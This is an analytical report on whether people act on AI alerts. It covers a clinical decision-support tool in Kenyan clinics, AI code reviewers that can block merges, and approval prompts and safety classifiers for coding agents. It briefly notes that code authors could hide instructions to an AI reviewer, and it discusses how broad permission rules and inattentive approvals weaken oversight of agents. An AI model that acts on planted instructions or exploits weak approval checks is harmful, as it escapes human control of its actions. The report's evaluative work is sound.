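| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
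| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The pop-up may have achieved little and the coaching a lot, but the two periods also differed in other ways. Early in the induction period, red alerts were slow and did not always appear, and Penda fixed these faults at about the time it began coaching. Some clinicians would also have become better at using the tool without any coaching. Chance could also explain the gap in the table. Judging by the confidence intervals, it would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time if the true reduction in treatment errors had been the same in both periods.

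The left-in-red rate has weaknesses as a target. The same model triggers an alert and determines whether it clears, so a clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes. Meta's code authors had a similar incentive to rework a change until its risk score fell. The model can also be wrong to keep an alert red. One clinician complained that it kept flagging injections even after the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The right target is therefore above zero, and managers who push for zero may be asking clinicians to follow bad advice.

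The averages also don't show that the coaching failed to reach some clinicians. The tenth of clinicians who left the fewest visits in red went from leaving up to 20% that way to almost none. Among those who left the most, the share rose again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which a first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Because first checks come before the model's feedback on that part of the record, clinicians must have been anticipating some of the alerts. They were probably practising better medicine and also learning what to write to avoid a red alert.

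### Twelve safety reports

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports about patients in the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other. These numbers are too small to show which group was safer. The individual reports are still useful because reviewers could check what AI Consult had recommended in each case, including advice that clinicians never saw.

Five of the cases were in the comparison group, where the tool ran in shadow mode and clinicians couldn't see its alerts. In three of them, the tool had raised red alerts that might have prevented the problem if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The hidden alerts had recommended examining the heart and lungs more closely.

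In three of the seven cases in the AI group, following AI Consult's advice would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One of these cases was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this happened early in the induction period, when the pop-ups were unreliable and Penda wasn't yet recording acknowledgements.

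Korom and colleagues cite the reports as evidence that clinicians ignored critical alerts in some cases. The infant's case doesn't clearly support this, since the alerts may never have reached the clinician, but it does support logging acknowledgements. A logged click helps investigators distinguish a software failure from a decision by the clinician, which require different remedies, though it doesn't prove that someone read the alert.

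In another three cases in the AI group, the tool itself missed the problem. In one, it failed to suggest a safer alternative to a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. The last case had too little documentation for the tool to have changed the outcome. The reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had created a new risk, but any harm that staff didn't notice would have gone unreported.

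### The 2026 trial of patient outcomes

A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better. It ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 at 16 of Penda's clinics. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

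The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which patients' clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

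The trial's raw figures are slightly worse with AI and its adjusted figures are better, so accounts of the trial differ depending on which they use. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted figure, a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

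The likely reason is that the two groups had different mixes of clinics. Kawangware contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group, while Pipeline contributed 90 to the AI group and 585 to the control group. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the AI group had more patients, perhaps because those patients are sicker, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse even if it had no effect. Here is an illustrative case with two clinics.

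| | Treatment failures with AI | Treatment failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 91 of 3,500 (2.6%) | 48 of 1,500 (3.2%) |
| Clinic B | 18 of 1,500 (1.2%) | 56 of 3,500 (1.6%) |
| Both clinics | 109 of 5,000 (2.2%) | 104 of 5,000 (2.1%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted comparison is more reliable here because it compares patients within the same clinic. The 2025 study mostly avoided the problem by dividing the clinicians at each clinic between the groups.

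The adjusted result still doesn't establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not independent confirmations because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

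The researchers had designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. That was an ambitious target for a tool that gives advice, especially when many of the patients would have recovered whatever the clinician did. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The comparison may also understate what AI Consult can do. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably been using the tool and may have kept habits they learned from it. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. A configuration error also briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult.

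In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of the panel rating a note higher were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the trial did not find clear improvements in several decisions, including antibiotic use for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure. These results suggest that better-rated notes may not lead to equally large changes in care, though some of the comparisons involved too few patients to rule out a benefit.

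The tool cost about four US cents per patient to run. Antibiotic costs were 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the 2025 study may not be an unavoidable effect of the alerts.

### How clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts

The trial also provides the best evidence on the quality of red alerts. The panel reviewed 1,000 of them and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (92%). It rated 40 as neutral and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

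Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and rejected it in 232 (23%). At least 150 of those 232 rejections were of sound advice, even assuming that clinicians rejected every neutral or unsafe alert. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases, so it must also have disapproved of many cases where clinicians partly followed the advice.

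These clinicians still followed the alerts more often than doctors follow many drug alerts. One reason may be that AI Consult's alerts are specific to the patient and usually right. Another may be that "partly followed" is a loose category that could include a clinician who added a missing detail but kept the wrong drug.

Advice can also be safe and appropriate but make little difference to the patient. Asking for another temperature reading is reasonable, but most patients will recover with or without it. The 92% doesn't measure how many alerts identified an error that mattered, so it isn't quite the tool's precision. This may partly explain why good alerts, which clinicians mostly followed to some extent, had no clear effect on treatment failure.

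The 42 poor recommendations are a reason not to turn red alerts into hard stops, since a near-hard stop caused delays in the Pennsylvania trial.

### Errors in yellow and green visits

A visit with a green tick could still contain errors. In the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues compared the physicians' ratings with the last colour the model gave each part of the record. Their figures include visits where the clinician couldn't see the colours.

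| Last colour | History errors | Errors in choice of tests | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

Errors in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment were about twice as common after red as after green, so the colours were informative in those areas. They were close to useless for the choice of tests. Physicians also found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended with no treatment concern flagged by the model. Some of these may reflect strict or inconsistent raters, but a clinician who assumes green means there is no error will miss some real ones.

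Most treatment errors occurred outside red visits. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, about 19% of visits ended in red for treatment, 63% in yellow and 17% in green. On that estimate, about a quarter of the visits with treatment errors ended in red and nearly two thirds in yellow. The compulsory pop-up covers the visits with the highest error rate, but yellow visits contain more errors because there are many more of them.

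Making yellow alerts compulsory might not help, because it would interrupt clinicians in most visits and some already complained of alert fatigue. An optional alert can also be enough to change a clinician's decision. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. One case can't show how often this happens, and Njeri says she finds the advice helpful only about half the time.

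Both studies used GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models available in late 2026. A newer model would probably miss fewer errors and give fewer false reassurances. But it may have less effect on how clinicians respond to red alerts, because most of GPT-4o's red alerts were already sound and clinicians still rejected many of them.

### Whether compulsory acknowledgement helped

Both studies compared AI Consult with no AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool got the model's advice, the yellow bells, the green ticks and the compulsory red pop-ups together, and in the 2025 study they also got coaching. Neither study had a group that saw the same red findings without having to acknowledge them, so neither can show how much of any benefit came from that requirement.

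In the 2025 study, among visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, diagnostic errors were 32% lower in the AI group, twice the reduction across all visits. This is consistent with the pop-ups causing much of the reduction. But optional advice might have helped just as much in those visits, because they had more errors to correct. The visits with red alerts may also differ between the two groups, since clinicians with the tool learned to avoid some red alerts and the model rechecked their records after each change.

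The early left-in-red figures suggest otherwise, because the rate hardly changed while clinicians had a compulsory pop-up but no coaching. Penda's later success also resembles the result of the American antibiotic trial, in which emails comparing clinicians with their peers had a more lasting effect than requiring them to justify their prescriptions. Penda's comparisons might have worked with optional alerts too. In the 2026 trial, the researchers added no incentives or enforcement to get clinicians to use the advice, so its results may not show what AI Consult could achieve with intensive coaching.

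Penda could test the pop-up by showing red findings as compulsory pop-ups to half of its clinicians and as optional bells to the other half, with the same coaching for everyone. Detecting a difference between left-in-red rates of 20% and 25% would take about 1,100 visits in each group if visits were independent, but several times more because visits to the same clinician are similar. Penda's clinics see enough patients to run this test in weeks. Independent physicians would still need to rate a sample of the visits, because the pop-up might make clinicians better at clearing red alerts without improving their decisions.

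## How do software companies use mandatory findings in AI code review?

Some software companies block a code change until its author responds to the most serious findings, while others leave every finding optional. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, blocks a change when its AI reviewer reports a critical problem. OpenAI and Atlassian, a maker of tools for software teams, have described AI reviewers whose comments developers can ignore. All three companies have published figures on how developers use these tools, but not on whether fewer faults reach users.

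### How GitHub blocks a merge

Merging a pull request adds its edits to the main version of the code. Administrators can require some automated checks, which normally must pass before anyone can merge.

GitHub's code-quality scanner can serve as a required check. In GitHub's worked example, a developer introduces several problems while reorganising code. The scanner comments on each one and labels it Error, Warning or Note, from most to least serious. The administrator has set the threshold at "Warning and above", so only the Error and the Warning block the merge.

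To clear a finding, the developer can accept the suggested fix, ask Copilot to write one, or dismiss the finding and give a reason. In the example, the developer accepts the fixes for the Error and the Warning, which unblocks the merge. The developer also dismisses a Note about a test file, giving the reason "Used in tests".

A dismissal applies only to the current pull request. The finding goes into the repository's backlog and appears again in future pull requests. This gives colleagues another chance to notice a mistaken dismissal, but false alarms also take up more time. If one appears in 20 later pull requests and each author spends two minutes on it, it takes another 40 minutes.

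The severity label comes from the rule that produced the finding and reflects the rule's expected impact in typical code. A missing check would therefore get the same label in the search page as in the refund code. The company could compensate by setting a stricter threshold for the refund code's repository.

Developers can accept a suggested fix with one click but must give a reason to dismiss a finding, which may encourage automation bias. GitHub advises them to accept a fix only if the finding is legitimate and the fix looks right, but the merge gate can't check whether they followed this advice.

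The scanner uses fixed rules to find problems, and AI writes the suggested fixes. GitHub's gate therefore doesn't show how well developers tolerate blocks based on a language model's judgement.

GitHub's *Resolving a block on your pull request* describes another block, for low test coverage, the share of code lines that automated tests run. If tests run 22% of the lines and the minimum is 50%, the developer has to add or change tests. The instructions mention no way to dismiss the block. But a test can run a line without checking that the result is right, so a developer can meet this requirement without making the code safer.

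### Cloudflare's AI reviewer

Cloudflare lets a language model block a merge. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with up to seven AI reviewers, each covering one subject, such as security or performance. An AI coordinator removes duplicate and doubtful findings, then posts a single review.

The system first sorts changes by size and location. The table shows the rules it uses and figures for the 30 days to 9 April 2026.

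| Tier | Which changes | AI agents | Reviews | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines in up to 20 files | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines in up to 20 files | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, or any change to a security-sensitive file | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 |

The tier determines how thoroughly the AI examines a change, not whether a developer has to respond. About 60% of reviews were in the full tier, so Cloudflare uses close examination for most reviews, not just a small sensitive category. But size is a crude guide to risk, since a two-line change to a refund calculation would get the trivial review unless its file path sounded security-related. Meta's finding that files with past incidents are the riskiest suggests that Cloudflare could improve the sorting by also using each file's incident history.

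At Cloudflare, the severity of the findings determines whether a developer has to respond. The system approves a change with one warning. If several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, it withdraws any earlier approval. It blocks the merge if the change has a critical finding or is otherwise unsafe for live systems. Cloudflare defines a critical finding as a problem that will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit.

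A developer who doesn't want to fix a finding can reply "won't fix" or "acknowledged", and the AI treats the finding as resolved. If the developer replies "I disagree", the coordinator reads the justification and either resolves the finding or argues back. This is an odd incentive, because a developer who explains an objection may face more resistance than one who gives no reason. GitHub's gate, by contrast, asks for a reason with every dismissal.

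A human reviewer can also comment "break glass", which forces an approval whatever the AI found. Engineers did this 288 times in the 30 days, or in 0.6% of the 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests). Cloudflare says it is proudest of this figure.

The 0.6% doesn't measure how often engineers override a block, because most merge requests probably had no block to override. Cloudflare's breakdown by reviewer lists 7,425 critical findings. If each was in a different merge request, engineers overrode about 4% of the blocks. But the number of blocked merge requests could be lower, because one merge request can have several critical findings and the system repeats unfixed ones each time it reviews new edits. If only 1,000 merge requests were blocked, the rate would be about 29%.

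Some of the 288 cases may not have been disagreements with the AI, since engineers can also break the glass when they need to ship an urgent repair or when the AI service is down. The count also leaves out "won't fix" replies, which are the easier way to refuse a finding. Cloudflare gives no figure for those replies, so its data can't show how often developers reject the AI's judgement.

Cloudflare describes the system's accuracy as "impressive" but doesn't report its precision. To limit false alarms, the company tells each reviewer what not to flag, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. The result is about 1.2 findings per review, which suggests that the reviewers are selective but doesn't show whether they flag the right problems.

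Cloudflare says the security reviewer has the highest share of findings rated critical, at 4%, but its own breakdown shows 8.6% for the code-quality reviewer. The code-quality reviewer produced 87% of all the critical findings in the breakdown, so most blocks probably come from ordinary coding faults rather than security holes.

Cloudflare says its AI reviewers struggle to detect faults that depend on the timing or order of events, and can't confirm that a change is compatible with every other system that uses the code. The fault in the refund code, which pays a customer twice after a badly timed network failure, could easily be one they miss.

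Blocking merges also makes the AI service part of the release process. Cloudflare's system switches to an older model when its preferred one is overloaded, and stops the specialist reviewers after 25 minutes. The median review takes 3 minutes and 39 seconds, but engineers often cancelled slow reviews because they thought the system had frozen. Cloudflare almost eliminated these cancellations by displaying a message every 30 seconds that the model was still thinking.

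The author of a code change writes some of the text the AI reads, including the description of the change, and could hide instructions to the AI there. The author has more reason to do this when the AI can block the merge than when it only comments. Cloudflare removes the tags that would let an author's text pass as part of the AI's instructions.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked customers out of checkout. Roytburg (2026) cites the Financial Times for these details in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The newspaper also reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted this reference before a meeting about the outages.

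Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘Proceed with caution’* that the reported rule requiring senior engineers to approve junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes came from an email by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology. He reportedly planned to use the meeting to introduce more guardrails.

Amazon denies that the rule exists and that AI-written code played any role in the incidents. It says only one incident involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and blames its systems for letting a user error spread too widely.

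Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, is sceptical of this defence because the AI still gave bad advice that an engineer acted on. That seems fair, but Amazon is also right that better safeguards could have limited the damage. Neither point shows whether the approval rule existed.

According to NDTV, which cites Business Insider, Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* quotes Treadwell calling the measures "controlled friction" and promising more durable safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others on AI agents.

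Amazon's denial and the reports of a reset could both be true. Amazon denied that there was a new requirement for engineers who use AI, while the reset reportedly applied to critical systems, perhaps whether or not the engineer had used AI to write the code. The reported sign-off for junior staff is harder to reconcile with the denial. Treadwell may have proposed it and then dropped it, or the newspaper may have misunderstood the plan, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

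The wiki incident gives the company with the refund code a reason to base a requirement on which system a change affects, not on whether AI wrote the change. A rule for AI-written code would not have covered an engineer who read bad advice and acted on it. Extra review of every change to a critical system could cover that case, but only if the engineer's action went through review. The news reports date from the start of the 90 days, so they can't show whether the reset reduced outages.

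### How often developers act on optional comments

OpenAI's AI reviewer examines every internal pull request, and many engineers also run it before they submit their code. Trębacz and colleagues report that when it comments on a pull request, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases. They describe no rule that blocks the merge, so the reviewer appears to be in trial mode in this respect.

OpenAI favours precision over recall, but it improved both by letting GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code. With this access, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it was given only the edited lines. A company can therefore make a tool's findings more worth answering by giving the tool more context, before it considers making a response mandatory.

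The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. If each of the Codex pull requests with comments had only one, authors would have changed about 17% of all the pull requests that Codex wrote.

The gap between 46% and 53% may arise because the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, or because the people responsible for that code understand it less well and are slower to see the problem. Trębacz and colleagues interpret the figures as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code.

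That comparison can't reveal faults that the reviewer doesn't notice. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model doing different tasks, so they may share blind spots. If Codex introduces a fault that the reviewer can't recognise, the reviewer leaves no comment and the action rate doesn't change. In a separate test on known faults, the reviewer found a larger share of the faults in human-written code than in Codex's code. The test included only faults that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it also provides little evidence about faults that both models miss.

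Atlassian's fuller evaluation, *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026), describes an AI reviewer that made more than 54,000 comments across over 1,900 of the company's repositories. Human reviewers keep the final decision. The researchers count a comment as resolved when developers change the lines it refers to in the next commit (a saved set of edits).

| Comments | Share followed by a code change |
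|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer, all comments | 52.7% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, on human-written pull requests | 53% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, on pull requests written by Codex | 46% |
| Atlassian's AI reviewer | 38.7% |
| Atlassian's human reviewers | 44.45% |

In Atlassian's figures, from less than a week in July 2025, the AI's comments led to changes almost as often as people's did. The human rate is a more sensible benchmark than 100%, because colleagues' comments often lead to no immediate change, and some may be questions or praise.

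The table doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Atlassian's, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it decides that a change addressed a comment, and the two companies' code and developers differ. Both reviewers also used models that are now old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Atlassian's case).

Atlassian also trained a small model to raise this rate by removing comments unlikely to lead to a change. The company trained it on more than 50,000 past AI comments, labelled by whether developers had resolved them. The filter probably removes a lot of vague or trivial advice, but it may also favour comments that are easy to act on, such as a suggestion to rename a variable, over a difficult question about how the refund code handles failed payments.

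At Atlassian, pull requests with AI comments took a median of 14.35 hours to complete, compared with 20.73 hours for those without. They also had fewer human comments, averaging 2.87 compared with 4.45. Atlassian didn't randomly assign AI comments, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also found that both measures fell significantly after the company introduced the tool widely. This strengthens the case that the tool caused the reductions, though other changes at Atlassian could have contributed.

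Fewer human comments could mean that the AI saved reviewers work, or that reviewers examined the code less carefully. In another Atlassian test, the AI's comments matched at least one human comment in location and meaning on only 7% of 1,468 older pull requests. This makes the first explanation less certain, because the AI mostly noticed different things from human reviewers and its comments may not replace the ones people stopped writing.

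OpenAI also reports that more than 80% of reactions to its reviewer's comments are positive. At Atlassian, engineers rarely clicked the buttons for rating a comment. If OpenAI's users rate comments as rarely, the 80% figure may come from a small group with unusually strong opinions.

### Why a resolved comment may not have prevented a defect

A developer may change a line for reasons unrelated to the comment. The comment may also have been about style. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues say that the comments developers at Atlassian most often resolved concerned readability, bugs and maintainability, and of these only bugs are faults.

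Incorrect comments can also lead to changes. One Atlassian engineer called a suggestion good but incorrect, and said it had highlighted something worth explaining in the code. If the engineer then added that explanation beside the line, it might help the next developer, but Atlassian's measure could count the comment as resolved even though the AI hadn't found a fault.

Even a correct finding about a fault prevents a defect only if nobody else would have caught the fault. The example below assumes 1,000 comments and uses OpenAI's rate of 52.7%.

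| | Favourable assumptions | Unfavourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Comments followed by a change | 527 | 527 |
| Share of those that concern possible faults | 50% | 25% |
| Share of those that are correct | 80% | 60% |
| Share that tests or colleagues would have missed | 40% | 20% |
| Defects kept from users | 84 | 16 |

The same action rate is consistent with 84 prevented defects or 16, and neither figure subtracts faults that developers introduced while responding. The rate can also understate the benefit, because a developer might fix the problem in a different file or a later commit, or remember the advice and avoid the same mistake later.

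Amazon's engineering leaders have similar doubts about other counts of activity. In a memo shared in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), they call measures such as the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warn that using them as targets could do harm. They prefer long-term outcomes, but say these take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. They have found that the simpler measures correlate well with results so far, so comment-action rates may still be useful for spotting a tool that developers have stopped reading.

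These rates are less informative when action is mandatory, because developers have to respond to pass the gate. The share of findings that developers fix is a slightly better measure than the share they respond to, but one-click fixes can inflate it.

A company could get better evidence by counting how many merged changes later need a bug fix, with and without the requirement. If 2% of changes normally need one and mandatory action reduces this to 1.6%, a randomised test would need about 17,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cloudflare's system reviews more than enough merge requests for that in a month, though the company would have to wait longer for the faults to appear.

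Of the three companies, only OpenAI mentions defects after merging. Trębacz and colleagues write that they have seen fewer merged pull requests that later need bug fixes, which they say is consistent with the reviewer catching faults and not just moving work elsewhere. They give no figures, time period or comparison group.

OpenAI's engineers may well have seen a real improvement, but the reviewer may not have caused it. OpenAI's coding models were improving at the same time, so the code may have had fewer faults before review. The company may also have changed its tests or the kind of work it was doing. And fewer bug fixes don't necessarily mean fewer bugs, since developers may not have found some bugs yet or may have fixed some as part of other changes.

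## Do people examine the AI actions they are asked to approve?

An approval prompt protects against an AI agent's mistakes only if the person answering it examines the request. In the largest experiment on this question, most people approved a command they should have stopped.

### How coding agents sort actions

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that let some actions run freely, require approval for others and refuse a few. In both, either the user or a second AI model can give the approval. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses its commands can reach, and it needs approval only to go beyond those limits. The table draws on Anthropic's guide to permission modes and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

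| Mode | What runs freely | Who decides on the rest | What the second AI refuses, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading project files, commands that change nothing | The user | – |
| Claude Code, auto | The same, plus most edits in the project folder | A classifier (a second AI model) | Deploying to a live system, mass deletion of cloud storage |
| Codex, default | Actions the sandbox allows | The user | – |
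| Codex, Auto-review | Actions the sandbox allows | A separate AI agent | Sending passwords to an untrusted destination |

Much of this sorting depends on whether an action can be undone. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit project files because developers can review those edits later in the project's version history, but a deployment can affect customers before anyone reviews it.

Users of Claude Code can add their own rules to allow an action, deny it or always require approval for it. A deny rule applies in every mode, and an ask rule prompts the user even in auto mode. The company with the refund code could write an ask rule for the command that deploys its payment service and leave other commands to the classifier.

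Telling the agent "wait until I review before deploying" gives weaker protection than a permission rule. The classifier takes such instructions into account, but they can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, so they don't depend on what remains in the conversation.

A refusal usually doesn't end the task. The agent is told why the second AI refused and looks for a safer method. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A Codex user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewing agent checks it again and can still refuse, which effectively blocks some kinds of action even when the user approves them.

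### Permission rules that are too broad

Many users avoid approval prompts by writing broad allow rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Python can run almost any program, so this rule lets the agent do almost anything without approval. OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as one that allows only the command for running a project's tests.

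Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. If these are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips approval prompts.

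These choices can contribute to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and identifies user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of those, actions ran without individual approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, such as a command without its effect on their files. Some reports involved both problems. Incident reports can't show how often broad rules cause harm, since people rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong.

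Claude Code ignores the broadest allow rules while auto mode is on, so the classifier can check the commands they cover. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because the software had changed only the text on the screen.

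The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, so the rest of this table can be calculated.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

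If Claude Code had blocked every command that the tester or the classifier rejected, it would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding human review to the classifier therefore raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that the testers stopped only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few difficult ones could account for the difference.

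The testers also stopped fewer commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. A tester could approve a dangerous command because she didn't read it or didn't understand it. The decline suggests that inattention was part of the problem, since a tester's technical knowledge shouldn't shrink during a session.

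But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the command at random. People who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster than others from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

### What the experiment can't show

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database were deleted. A developer protecting her company's refund system might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure therefore may not reflect how developers behave at work.

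Anthropic designed and ran the comparison on its own product and published it to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. Small design choices can't easily explain so large a gap, but a different selection of commands could have changed both rates. A classifier may also spot a command inserted into an unrelated task more easily than a real mistake that looks like part of the job.

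The published results also don't include how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands in the experiment. These rates matter because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. Auto mode is much more selective, since an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions in another Anthropic test.

The most important limitation is that the experiment had no group that saw only a few prompts, all for risky actions. It tested how people responded to a dangerous request mixed in with routine ones, because agents have commonly used approval prompts for both. It doesn't show that people would be equally careless if a prompt appeared once a week and only before a payment.

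### What developers say about their own habits

Many developers say they approve actions without much thought. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

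About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This suggests that prompts limited to these actions might get more attention, but the survey didn't measure behaviour, and people may overestimate their own care.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to examine approval prompts more carefully than other developers do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review also comes too late to prevent some harm. For example, a command can expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

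Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approvals either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, an adjustment they needed because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives the refund company a reason to doubt that a warning email would fix the problem.

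A similar decline appears when people review code written by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that among reviewers whose approval rate changed meaningfully over time, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% less likely. The paper's analysis of reviewers' comments suggests that the increase in approvals came more from habit than from well-founded trust, though better code could also justify more approvals.

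### Clearer and rarer prompts

A better approval prompt should help if people approve bad requests because the prompt doesn't show the important facts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using 960 decisions made by 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier.

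Each of four groups saw a different prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
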